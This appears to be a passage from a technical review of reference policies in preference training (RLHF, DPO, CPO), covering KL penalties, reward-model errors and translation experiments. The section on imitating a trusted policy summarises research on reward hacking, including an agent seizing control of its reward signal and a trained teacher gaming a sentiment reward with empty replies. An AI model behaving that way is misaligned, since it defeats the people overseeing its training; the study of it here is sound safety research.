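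The minus infinity comes from the KL penalty. People's actual reward stays finite, and how bad the policy is for them depends on how bad C is, which can't be determined from the data. The penalty is infinite only if the reference gives C a probability of exactly zero, and a language model normally gives every string at least a tiny probability. If the reference gave C a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the KL divergence of (0.24, 0.66, 0.10) would be about 6.4 instead of infinite. That is still a very large penalty in an example where the best possible value is 0.62.

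Whether real training moves probability to uncovered responses depends on how the model generalises. Pan and colleagues claim to prove that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the data do not include it. Their proof assumes that each response's probability can change independently, but probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the covered responses lose overall goes to the others. Song and colleagues simulated DPO with 500 unrelated responses, only half of which appeared in the comparisons. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no evidence about whether those responses were good.

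Generalisation can also help. In another simulation, 100 responses shared a set of 16 features, and the comparisons covered 50 of the responses but not the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the unseen best response, because the features of the compared responses were enough to infer its reward. Language models also share parameters between responses, so the three-response counterexample shows a worst case for them rather than typical behaviour.

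RLHF avoids the counterexample by sampling responses from the policy during training. A policy that answers C a tenth of the time soon produces C in a sample, and RLHF then penalises it for departing from the reference. DPO never samples from the policy, so it applies the reference only to the responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward never exceeds R′ in absolute value, the KL divergence of the optimal RLHF policy from the reference is at most 2R′/β. Without that limit, a very large mistaken reward for C would bring the counterexample back, but developers commonly clip or normalise rewards during training.

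This guarantee can be loose. With rewards capped at 2 and β = 0.05, it allows a KL divergence of 80. Even a small KL divergence permits huge changes in the probability of individual responses. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference could give some response 1% of the time, e¹⁰⁰ times as often as the reference does. Their guarantee for RLHF therefore includes the largest such ratio among policies close to the reference, and it is useful only if that ratio is moderate. They call this weaker condition local coverage.

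One practical remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on responses that the policy has just generated. It needs no labels for these responses and no reward model. For summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the human-written ones 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. The KL divergence from the reference was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO was still worse than PPO, which suggests that coverage explains only part of the gap between DPO and RLHF. Sampling also slows training, and one pass through a chat dataset took 18 hours with HyPO, compared with 3 with DPO.

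Online sampling keeps the policy within the responses the reference can produce, but it does not add the ones the reference lacks. If C were the best answer, RLHF with this reference would still never give it.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safety limit, reasoning that a policy close to a decent reference cannot behave very badly. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail even with an ideal reference when reward errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows.

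Suppose the reference produces a response with a learned reward above t with probability t⁻³, which is a heavy tail. Another policy could produce such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference. For any t, these responses add at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. For t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the divergence is about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same construction gives a divergence of about 10 in both cases, so the KL penalty can discourage it.

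Changing the reference does not fix the heavy-tailed case, because the flaw is in the reward and the reference gives some probability to the responses that the reward overrates.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but leaves open whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for quality to rise. They worry more about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They argue from a toy model, without a proof, that once the average reward is large, a policy held to a fixed KL divergence gains more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

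They also searched for exploits directly by optimising token sequences for high reward under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best sequence scored only about 2 points more than a typical response, and the reference model, Llama 2-chat, gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so the result is reassuring about this method of attack but weaker evidence about others.

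Light-tailed errors can still mislead optimisation if they depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses but large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with lucky errors, so stronger optimisation never reaches the very good ones. They use this general kind of dependence to explain other researchers' earlier experiments, in which more optimisation eventually lowered true quality.

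Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, real financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### A reference that imitates a trusted policy

Nobody can compute a careful person's probabilities, so the obvious substitute is a model trained to imitate that person. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty towards such an imitator is an unreliable safety limit, however well the imitator has learned. This failure comes from the reference, unlike the one Kwa and colleagues describe.

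A policy can be close in KL divergence to the imitator, and the imitator close to the person, while the policy is far from the person. Suppose the person never takes action X and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Imitation learning minimises KL(person ‖ imitator), which is only −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 here. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet it takes X one time in a hundred, so KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite. The 2ε bound does not help, because it needs the two references to be close on every response, and imitation makes them close only on what the person usually does.

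One might hope that more data would drive the imitator's probability of X to zero. Cohen and colleagues show that this fails in new situations, even for an ideal learner. Their learner is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight. The argument has four steps:

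- Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and pick a simple event that has never happened so far.
- Write a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event happens, and from then on acts to maximise the agent's reward. This needs only a little extra code if the reward and the event are simple to describe.
- Both hypotheses have made identical predictions up to now, so no amount of past data can lower the weight of the second relative to the first.
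- When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability that depends on the length of the extra code. The agent can switch to that behaviour by paying a KL cost once.

If the extra code were 20 bits long, the imitator would give the switch a weight of at least about one in a million, and the one-time KL penalty would be at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence under the natural logarithm). The penalty does not grow with the agent's lifetime or depend on how safely the person behaves. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

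The result matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it is, using earlier work on badly specified goals and the example of an agent whose surest route to reward is to take control of the reward signal. How much the result matters in practice also depends on the length of the extra code. They describe the fixed part as small, about enough for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But 1,000 bits would already mean a KL divergence of about 690 nats, and a limit far below that might still restrain the agent.

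To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference. After each reply, a sentiment classifier rated the student's mood from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. The usual KL penalty was hard to tune because it either failed to constrain the policy once it had found a good strategy or stopped it from learning anything. They therefore gave the policy a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

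With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student tended to reply with nothing too, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, the reference also gave high probability to continued silence, so staying silent used almost none of what was left. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with less success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

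A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data, though they estimated this rather than measured it. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from the process that produced the data than from Mixtral's model of that process, as the argument predicts.

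The experiment supports the claim that a policy can use a small budget to steer a reference into a simple and unusual pattern, but it does not support the whole theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian learner, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity of silence does not come from its high reward, as it would in their theory. They also did only three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because its policy had learned too little. On the other hand, budgets of 10 and 20 nats are modest, since the DPO policies of Song and colleagues ended up 45 and 69 nats from their references on summaries of at most 53 tokens.

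When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total KL budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, although the KL divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence over a whole interaction rather than the average per token.

Replacing the KL divergence with another distance would not solve the problem. Total variation distance measures how much probability one must move to turn one policy into the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the limit is on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the reference is the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

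They propose changing the imitator so that it never gives an action more probability than the person would. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by how well they are supported and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability it has under any remaining hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, the person takes A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for X. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that found both equally plausible would give X a probability of 0.1. The pessimistic imitator gives 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and nothing to X, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the person for help.

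If the correct hypothesis was in the original set and α is small enough, it stays in the set with high probability. The imitator's probabilities are then never higher than the person's, so any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the person. A policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the person. This only requires that the substitute's probabilities never exceed the trusted policy's, whereas the 2ε bound requires the two policies to be close.

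The method is not yet usable, because the exact version cannot be computed and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. Training several imitators and taking the lowest probability among them might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the imitators might all miss the same possibility. A policy held this close to human behaviour may also be unable to do some of what a more capable system could. It also needs a person to answer its questions, although in theory it should ask less and less often as it learns.

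## A bound that removes the ideal policy from the loss

Developers who use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy still have to build and run it. Xu and colleagues argue that if the reference were the ideal policy, they could leave it out of the loss, because a simpler loss without it is an upper bound on the original. Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), comes from machine translation. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) lists it with RLHF and DPO among the methods that renewed interest in preference learning in that field.

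In translation research, "reference" can also mean a reference translation, which is a human-written translation that comes with a dataset. A reference translation is a single text, whereas a reference policy is a probability distribution over texts. CPO involves both, because human translations are one source of its preference pairs.

Cost was one motive for dropping the reference policy. DPO keeps a frozen second model in memory and runs it on every response, which Xu and colleagues count as twice the memory and twice the computation in the forward pass. (With a fixed dataset, a developer can avoid much of this by computing the reference's log-probabilities once and storing them.) A uniform reference costs nothing. Leaving aside what "uniform" means for responses of different lengths, it gives y_w and y_l the same probability, so the two terms cancel and the loss becomes

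L(π_θ; U) = average of −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)).

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the CPO paper compares this loss with the DPO loss whose reference is the target policy π_w. For every trained policy,

L(π_θ; π_w) + C ≤ L(π_θ; U), where C is the average of β log π_w(y_l|x).

For one preference pair, let a = π_θ(y_w|x)^β and b = π_θ(y_l|x)^β, and let p and q be the same powers of the reference's probabilities for y_w and y_l. The proof has four steps:

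- Assume that the target policy always gives the chosen response, so π_w(y_w|x) = 1 and p = 1.
- Expand the logistic function. The DPO loss for the pair becomes −log a − log q + log(aq + b).
- Add log q, which equals β log π_w(y_l|x). It does not depend on θ, so it has no effect on training, and its average over the data is C. This leaves −log a + log(aq + b).
- Replace q with 1. Since q is a power of a probability, it is at most 1, and the replacement can only raise the expression. The result, −log a + log(a + b), is the uniform loss.

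The target policy has now disappeared from the loss.

### Testing the bound

The bound holds without assuming p = 1. For any reference, the DPO loss on a pair is log(1 + bp/(aq)). Adding log(q/p) gives log(q/p + b/a), while the uniform loss is log(1 + b/a). The sum is at most the uniform loss exactly when q ≤ p, that is, when the reference gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. This is the only condition on the reference, so a model that put nearly all its probability on gibberish would still satisfy the bound if it gave the chosen response 10⁻³⁰ and the rejected one 10⁻³¹.

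If the reference favours the rejected response, the inequality reverses. In the three-response example, the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For a pair with C chosen and A rejected at β = 1, q/p is 2.5, and the uniform loss is below the shifted DPO loss. The DPO loss is also below the uniform loss without any constant. So for every reference that gives both responses a positive probability, the uniform loss plus some constant is an upper bound on the DPO loss. The existence of such a bound is therefore no evidence that the reference is good or that a uniform one can replace it.

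The inequality needs its constant when the reference favours the chosen response. Suppose the target policy, used as the reference, gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.001, and the trained policy favours the chosen response by 2 to 1. At β = 1, the DPO loss is log(1 + 900/2) ≈ 6.11 and the uniform loss is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the inequality is false without the constant. Xu and colleagues omit the constant from the theorem in their conference slides. *InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025), which applies CPO to a model that writes search queries, also describes the method as minimising an upper bound of DPO and doesn't mention a constant.

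The proof's assumption makes the constant infinite. If π_w(y_w|x) = 1, every other response has probability zero, including y_l, so log π_w(y_l|x) is minus infinity. The DPO loss is then plus infinity, and its sum with the constant is undefined. As q/p shrinks towards zero, however, the sum approaches log(b/a), which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the policy makes the rejected response less likely. A training step on log(b/a) gives every pair full weight, however well the policy already ranks it, which is the kind of training that Rafailov and colleagues warned against. In this limit, the uniform loss is arguably safer to minimise than the quantity it bounds.

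The constant is finite for the earlier target policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.001, where q/p = 1/900 at β = 1. The table compares the two losses, and the weight each gives the pair in a training step, as the trained policy improves.

| Trained policy's odds, chosen to rejected | DPO loss plus constant | Uniform loss | Gap | Weight with target reference | Weight with uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
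| 1 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −2.29 | 0.10 | 2.39 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 100 | −4.50 | 0.01 | 4.51 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 900 | −6.11 | 0.00 | 6.11 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The gap grows toward log 900 ≈ 6.8 as the policy improves, so the bound is loosest for the policies that training is supposed to produce. At odds of 100 to 1, the uniform loss has almost stopped training on the pair, while the target-reference loss still gives it about ninety times as much weight. Even at 900 to 1, where the trained policy has the target's odds, the target-reference loss has a weight of one half, so the policy overshoots.

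If the target policy allows for disagreement, the condition fails on some pairs. Suppose the target is the optimum of the three-response example at β = 1, roughly (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). In the 12% of comparisons between A and C where people choose A, the target gives the rejected response, C, a higher probability, so the inequality fails. Averaged over all comparisons of A with C, the inequality still holds unless the trained policy makes A more than about 4.5 times as likely as C.

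The same algebra also shows that, on any pair, the uniform loss and the DPO loss differ by at most β times the size of the reference margin. The CPO experiments use β = 0.1, and the target policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.001 has a margin of 6.8, so the two losses differ by at most 0.68. The uniform loss is therefore a good approximation when β is small or the reference hardly favours either response. The proof assumes nearly the opposite, that the reference is certain of the chosen response.

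Even then, similar losses can have very different minima, because changing the reference shifts the optimal odds by the same factor at every β. The theorem shows that lowering the uniform loss lowers an upper bound on a shifted DPO loss, but not that the resulting policy is close to the one DPO would find with the target policy as reference. It also does not show whether a uniform reference is better than an SFT model.

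### The likelihood term

CPO is more than the uniform loss. Like DPO's loss, the uniform loss does not stop probability from moving to responses outside the pair. A policy that gives the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.004 and 0.002. Xu and colleagues therefore require the average of KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) to stay below a small number ε. They turn this constraint into a penalty, set its weight to 1, and use the assumption π_w(y_w|x) = 1 to reduce it to −log π_θ(y_w|x). The complete CPO loss is

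average of [−log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)) − log π_θ(y_w|x)].

The added term, which Xu and colleagues call a behaviour cloning regulariser, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. In the example it is about 0.9 for the first policy and 5.5 for the second, so it strongly favours the first.

The likelihood term has a firmer basis than the bound, because its derivation does not need the extreme assumption. The chosen responses are by definition samples from the target policy π_w, so averaging −log π_θ(y_w|x) over them is enough to estimate KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) plus the entropy of π_w, which training cannot change. Hu and colleagues' compositional loss has the same form as CPO at β = 1, except that its likelihood term uses samples from the reference policy.

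The likelihood term also counteracts a side effect of DPO. If π_w, the distribution of chosen responses, really were the reference, any change DPO made to the policy would lower the average log-probability of those responses. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that the average implicit reward of a reference's own responses equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has changed. CPO's likelihood term penalises this KL divergence, with π_w as the reference.

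An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in the same paper fits this account. When the researchers fine-tuned the model before DPO, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during training, although the difference between them grew. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) also deals with falling probabilities, but keeps a reference policy. It proposes a loss that replaces the trained policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference's. The mixture cannot fall to zero while the reference gives the response some probability, so pushing the rejected response's probability to zero is no longer enough to minimize the loss. The paper also proves a lower bound on the probability of the chosen response, provided every training step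 lowers the loss.

### CPO in translation

Xu and colleagues tested CPO on ALMA-13B-LoRA, which had also supplied some of their candidate translations. The training set had about 22,000 preference pairs in ten translation directions, between English and each of Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. About 2,000 of these pairs had human labels, which made little difference to the results. They trained for one pass through the data with β = 0.1 and updated only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size.

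The table compares CPO with DPO and with plain SFT on the chosen translations. The test sentences came from the WMT translation competitions of 2021 and 2022. The scores are averages from KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two automatic scorers which were also used to select the preference pairs. Both judge a translation against the source sentence and need no human translation. The row for DPO with a likelihood term comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix.

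| | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

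In translation out of English, CPO gained about 3 points on KIWI-XXL and passed GPT-4, while the scores of SFT and DPO both fell. Xu and colleagues use a rule of thumb from earlier work, by which a difference of 1.24 points on KIWI-XXL or XCOMET agrees with human judgement about 80% of the time. CPO's 3-point gain is well above this threshold. Into English, CPO gained only 0.93 points on KIWI-XXL but 2.37 on XCOMET, and SFT on the chosen translations achieved much of both gains.

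These scorers both selected the preference data and evaluated the model, so its gains could reflect their biases rather than better translations. To check, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the preference data with only one of the scorers, and the model improved on the other by similar amounts. It also gained about a point on BLEURT, a metric from a different family. They argue that the scorers must be hard to game, because SFT and DPO, trained on the same data, failed to raise the scores for translation out of English. This argument is weak, since a method that optimises better may also exploit a scorer better.

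BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 31.87 to 27.03 for translations from English. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for strong models because it penalises good translations that use different words.

Human ratings are the most direct evidence. Four bilingual speakers each scored two English translations of 100 Chinese sentences, one from the starting model and one from the CPO model, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 6, the starting model averaged 4.86 and the CPO model 5.16. Raters preferred the CPO model's translation 37.5% of the time and the starting model's 22.2% of the time, and gave both the same score 40.3% of the time. The study covers only Chinese-to-English translation and does not compare CPO with SFT or DPO, so it supports the claim that the model improved but does not show that CPO's loss is better than theirs.

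### Which part of CPO earns the gain

CPO differs from DPO in its uniform reference and its likelihood term, and the DPO run with a likelihood term separates their effects. Out of English, CPO beats plain DPO by 3.67 points on KIWI-XXL. Adding the likelihood term to DPO accounts for 2.67 of those points, and replacing the SFT reference with a uniform one accounts for the other 1.00. By the rule of thumb, a 1-point difference agrees with human judgement about 75% of the time. Into English, changing the reference adds only 0.01 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO was missing the likelihood term as a regulariser and that the uniform loss saves memory without reducing quality. They kept β at 0.1, and DPO is sensitive to β, so a better-tuned DPO might have scored higher.

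A later experiment shows that preference losses for translation can depend heavily on the likelihood term. In *X-ALMA*, Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) trained a model for 50 languages and compared several losses on a group of six, including Japanese, Finnish and Georgian. For translation from English, the fine-tuned model scored 90.1 on COMET-22, a metric that uses a human translation. DPO lowered the score to 53.6, but adding the likelihood term brought it back to 90.2. SimPO, which has no reference policy, scored 16.7 without the likelihood term and 89.7 with it. DPO's fixed reference policy therefore did not prevent the collapse, and SimPO nearly matched the fine-tuned model without one once the likelihood term was added.

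The likelihood term is not enough by itself, however. SFT on the chosen translations uses only that term, and it lowered the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English. The quality of the rejected translations matters too. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen ones, corrupted by randomly deleting and swapping words, the gain out of English shrank from 3.08 points to 0.47. This suggests that the model learns from the contrast with good but flawed translations, which plain SFT leaves out.

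It is less clear why so small a contrast has such an effect. If each prompt has one pair and the model is flexible enough, SFT on the chosen translation and CPO have the same exact minimum, a policy that always gives that translation. Any advantage of CPO must then come from how training approaches that minimum and how the model generalises to other sentences. The rejected response also has little influence in the loss as written, where a training step raises log π_θ(y_w|x) with a coefficient between 1 and 1.1 and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) with a coefficient of at most 0.1. The preference term has more relative weight if the software averages the likelihood term over tokens, as fine-tuning code commonly does.

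The contrast can also do harm. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) reran CPO with the same starting model, code and settings. When they selected the pairs with XCOMET, CPO again beat SFT on translation out of English, scoring 83.60 on KIWI-XXL against 81.67 for SFT and 81.17 for the starting model. But CPO lowered the model's overlap with human translations, measured by the character-based metric chrF, from 49.49 to 47.69, while SFT raised it slightly.

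Human translations in the data caused much of both effects. Without them, chrF rose to 50.67, but CPO's lead over SFT on KIWI-XXL shrank from 1.93 points to 0.64. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the human translation the chosen response in every pair, CPO fell below the starting model on every metric. Its chrF dropped to 39.81, so training that always preferred human translations made the output much less like them. SFT on the same human translations raised chrF to 50.12. This may be the effect that Pan and colleagues' formula describes, in which a preference loss exaggerates whatever distinguishes the source of the chosen responses from that of the rejected ones.

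Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got steadier results by drawing all candidates from the starting model itself. They sampled 50 translations of each sentence and tuned the quality of the chosen and rejected ones. For translation out of English, CPO then reached 83.47 on KIWI-XXL, almost the same as with three sources, and chrF fell only to 49.11. This data is also closer to the original DPO recipe.

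*X-ALMA* attributes the harm to pairs that are too similar. Two good translations of a sentence may differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of most of the words in the chosen one. To reduce this "over-rejection", *X-ALMA* multiplies the rejected response's log-probability in the CPO loss by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the model gives the two translations similar average log-probabilities per token. For translation out of English on the six languages, this raised COMET-22 from 90.1 with SFT alone to 90.6, and BLEU from 26.5 to 27.8. Ordinary CPO raised COMET-22 only to 90.2 and lowered BLEU to 22.2.

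## The supervised fine-tuned model as the reference

CPO leaves the reference policy out of the loss, but most developers who use DPO keep one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) describes the SFT model as the usual choice. That model already exists when preference training begins, and developers can compute its probabilities in advance, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did.

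The SFT model is also the starting point of training, so every pair begins with the same weight of 0.5. With a different reference, the starting weights could vary from pair to pair. Suppose the starting policy gives both responses in a pair equal probability, but the reference favours the chosen one by a log-probability margin of 50, which is possible when responses run to hundreds of tokens. At β = 0.1, the pair would start with a weight of σ(5) ≈ 0.99. If the reference favoured the rejected response by the same margin, the weight would be 0.007, and the pair would have almost no effect on training from the first step.

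The theoretical reason for using the SFT model as the reference holds only when that model generated the preference pairs, because it is then the data-generating policy. It is never the target policy, since developers train it further to get a better one.

### A reference fitted to the chosen responses

Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model behind Anthropic's dialogue data, so they fitted Pythia 2.8B to the chosen responses instead. The fitted reference is

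π_ref = the policy π that maximises the average of log π(y_w|x).

The fitted model was both the starting point and the reference for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting replies with the preferred replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies. It did about as well as drawing 128 replies from the fitted model and keeping the one that a learned reward model scored highest, which takes much more computation. The experiment shows that a fitted reference can work, but not how much performance is lost by using it instead of the true source.

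Fine-tuning brings the reference closer to the text in the dataset. A pretrained model that has never seen dialogue data in this format may assign both replies low probability for reasons unrelated to their quality, and those reasons would affect its reference margins. After fine-tuning, the reference tends to produce text like the chosen replies.

A gap remains because the chosen responses are a biased sample of the source's output. In the three-response example, suppose the source is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and people compare independent draws from it according to the Bradley–Terry model. The chosen responses then have a distribution of about (0.35, 0.34, 0.30), and a model fine-tuned to fit them perfectly has this distribution as well. With that model as the reference, DPO applies people's preferences a second time, since they have already raised C from 0.20 to 0.30. At β = 1, the optimum is about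 (0.10, 0.26, 0.64), whereas using the true source as the reference would give (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

A developer who trusts the labels may not mind this overshoot. But a fitted reference is close to π_w, so DPO will tend to lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Fitting also does little to improve coverage, because the dataset does not include the other responses the source would have given.

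### How strongly to hold the policy to the SFT model

Developers who have a reference still have to choose β. Liu and colleagues tested this choice with two SFT models of 7 billion parameters: the fine-tuned Mistral 7B that the developers of the chat model Zephyr started from, and Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2. Each model served as its own reference.

The training data were 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In this dataset, different language models wrote four responses to each prompt, so neither SFT model was the data-generating policy. GPT-4 scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. Liu and colleagues trained for three passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs.

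The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score over 804 prompts and two kinds of ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, and policy accuracy is the share in which it has the higher probability under the model. All figures are percentages.

| β | Mistral: score | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
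|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6 | 70.4 | degenerate | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Zephyr and Tulu 2 were both originally trained with β = 0.1. Both models scored higher with a smaller β, but only up to a point. Mistral's score fell from 16.25 at β = 0.01 to 12.36 at β = 0.005, and Tulu 2 degenerated at 0.005. A third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

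The exact best β is uncertain. With 804 prompts, a win rate of about 15% has a standard error of more than one point, so Mistral's scores at 0.02 and 0.01 are indistinguishable, and Tulu 2's gain over β = 0.1 could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also chose the best β on the same benchmark they report, and they used GPT-4 as the judge, with no human ratings. The breakdown at very small β is clearer, because it appeared in two of the three models and the third model's score fell sharply.

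Comparing the probability of individual tokens before and after DPO helps explain why small values of β are risky. As β decreased, a larger share of tokens had large changes in probability. Among common tokens, the end-of-response marker had the largest drop, so the models wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, Mistral's answers were about 75% longer than the SFT model's. The KL penalty applies to the response as a whole, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes in a few tokens, such as a drop of 10 in log-probability, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

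In the same study, DPO with the best β outscored the reference-free losses. A stronger reference helped only if it was related to the model being trained.

### Why the SFT model limits improvement

Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of held-out pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Length is one likely reason. The log-probability of a response is a sum of negative terms, one per token, so a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one. If GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores, the reference margin will often be negative regardless of what the SFT model has learned about quality.

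At β = 0.1, DPO raised the implicit reward's accuracy to 71.8% but the policy's accuracy to only 49.5%. The two accuracies can differ because the policy's margin on a pair, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), equals the reference margin plus the difference in implicit reward divided by β. If the reference margin is −40 and the implicit reward of the chosen response is 2 points higher, the policy margin at β = 0.1 is −40 + 20 = −20, so the policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability even though the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. At β = 0.01, the same difference in implicit reward adds 200, which reverses the policy's ranking.

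One might expect training to keep increasing the implicit reward until the policy ranks the pair correctly, especially when each pair has only one label and the loss has no finite minimum. It slows down because of the weight that each pair has in a training step,

w = σ(β × (reference margin − policy margin)).

This weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the policy margin has risen 2.2/β above the reference margin. At β = 0.1, that is a rise of 22, which takes a pair that started at −40 to −18. The model still gives the rejected response about 66 million times the probability of the chosen one, but the pair has lost most of its influence. If the policy margin reached zero, the weight would be only 0.018, compared with 0.40 at β = 0.01. This helps to explain why a smaller β raised policy accuracy so much. The gradient is also multiplied by β, but optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a factor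 that is the same for every pair.

Policy accuracy alone is a poor measure of quality, because a model can rank two responses correctly and still rarely produce either of them. Mistral's accuracy was highest, at 70.4%, when β was 0.005, but its AlpacaEval score had dropped at that setting.

### Ignoring negative reference margins

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls the early loss of weight "premature satisfaction" and treats it as the main defect of DPO's reference.

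A stronger reference only partly solves the problem. One comparison on UltraFeedback used three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reference: the pretrained model, the SFT model and a model already trained on preferences with SimPO. Stronger references had fewer negative margins, but even the SimPO model had them on about 45% of pairs.

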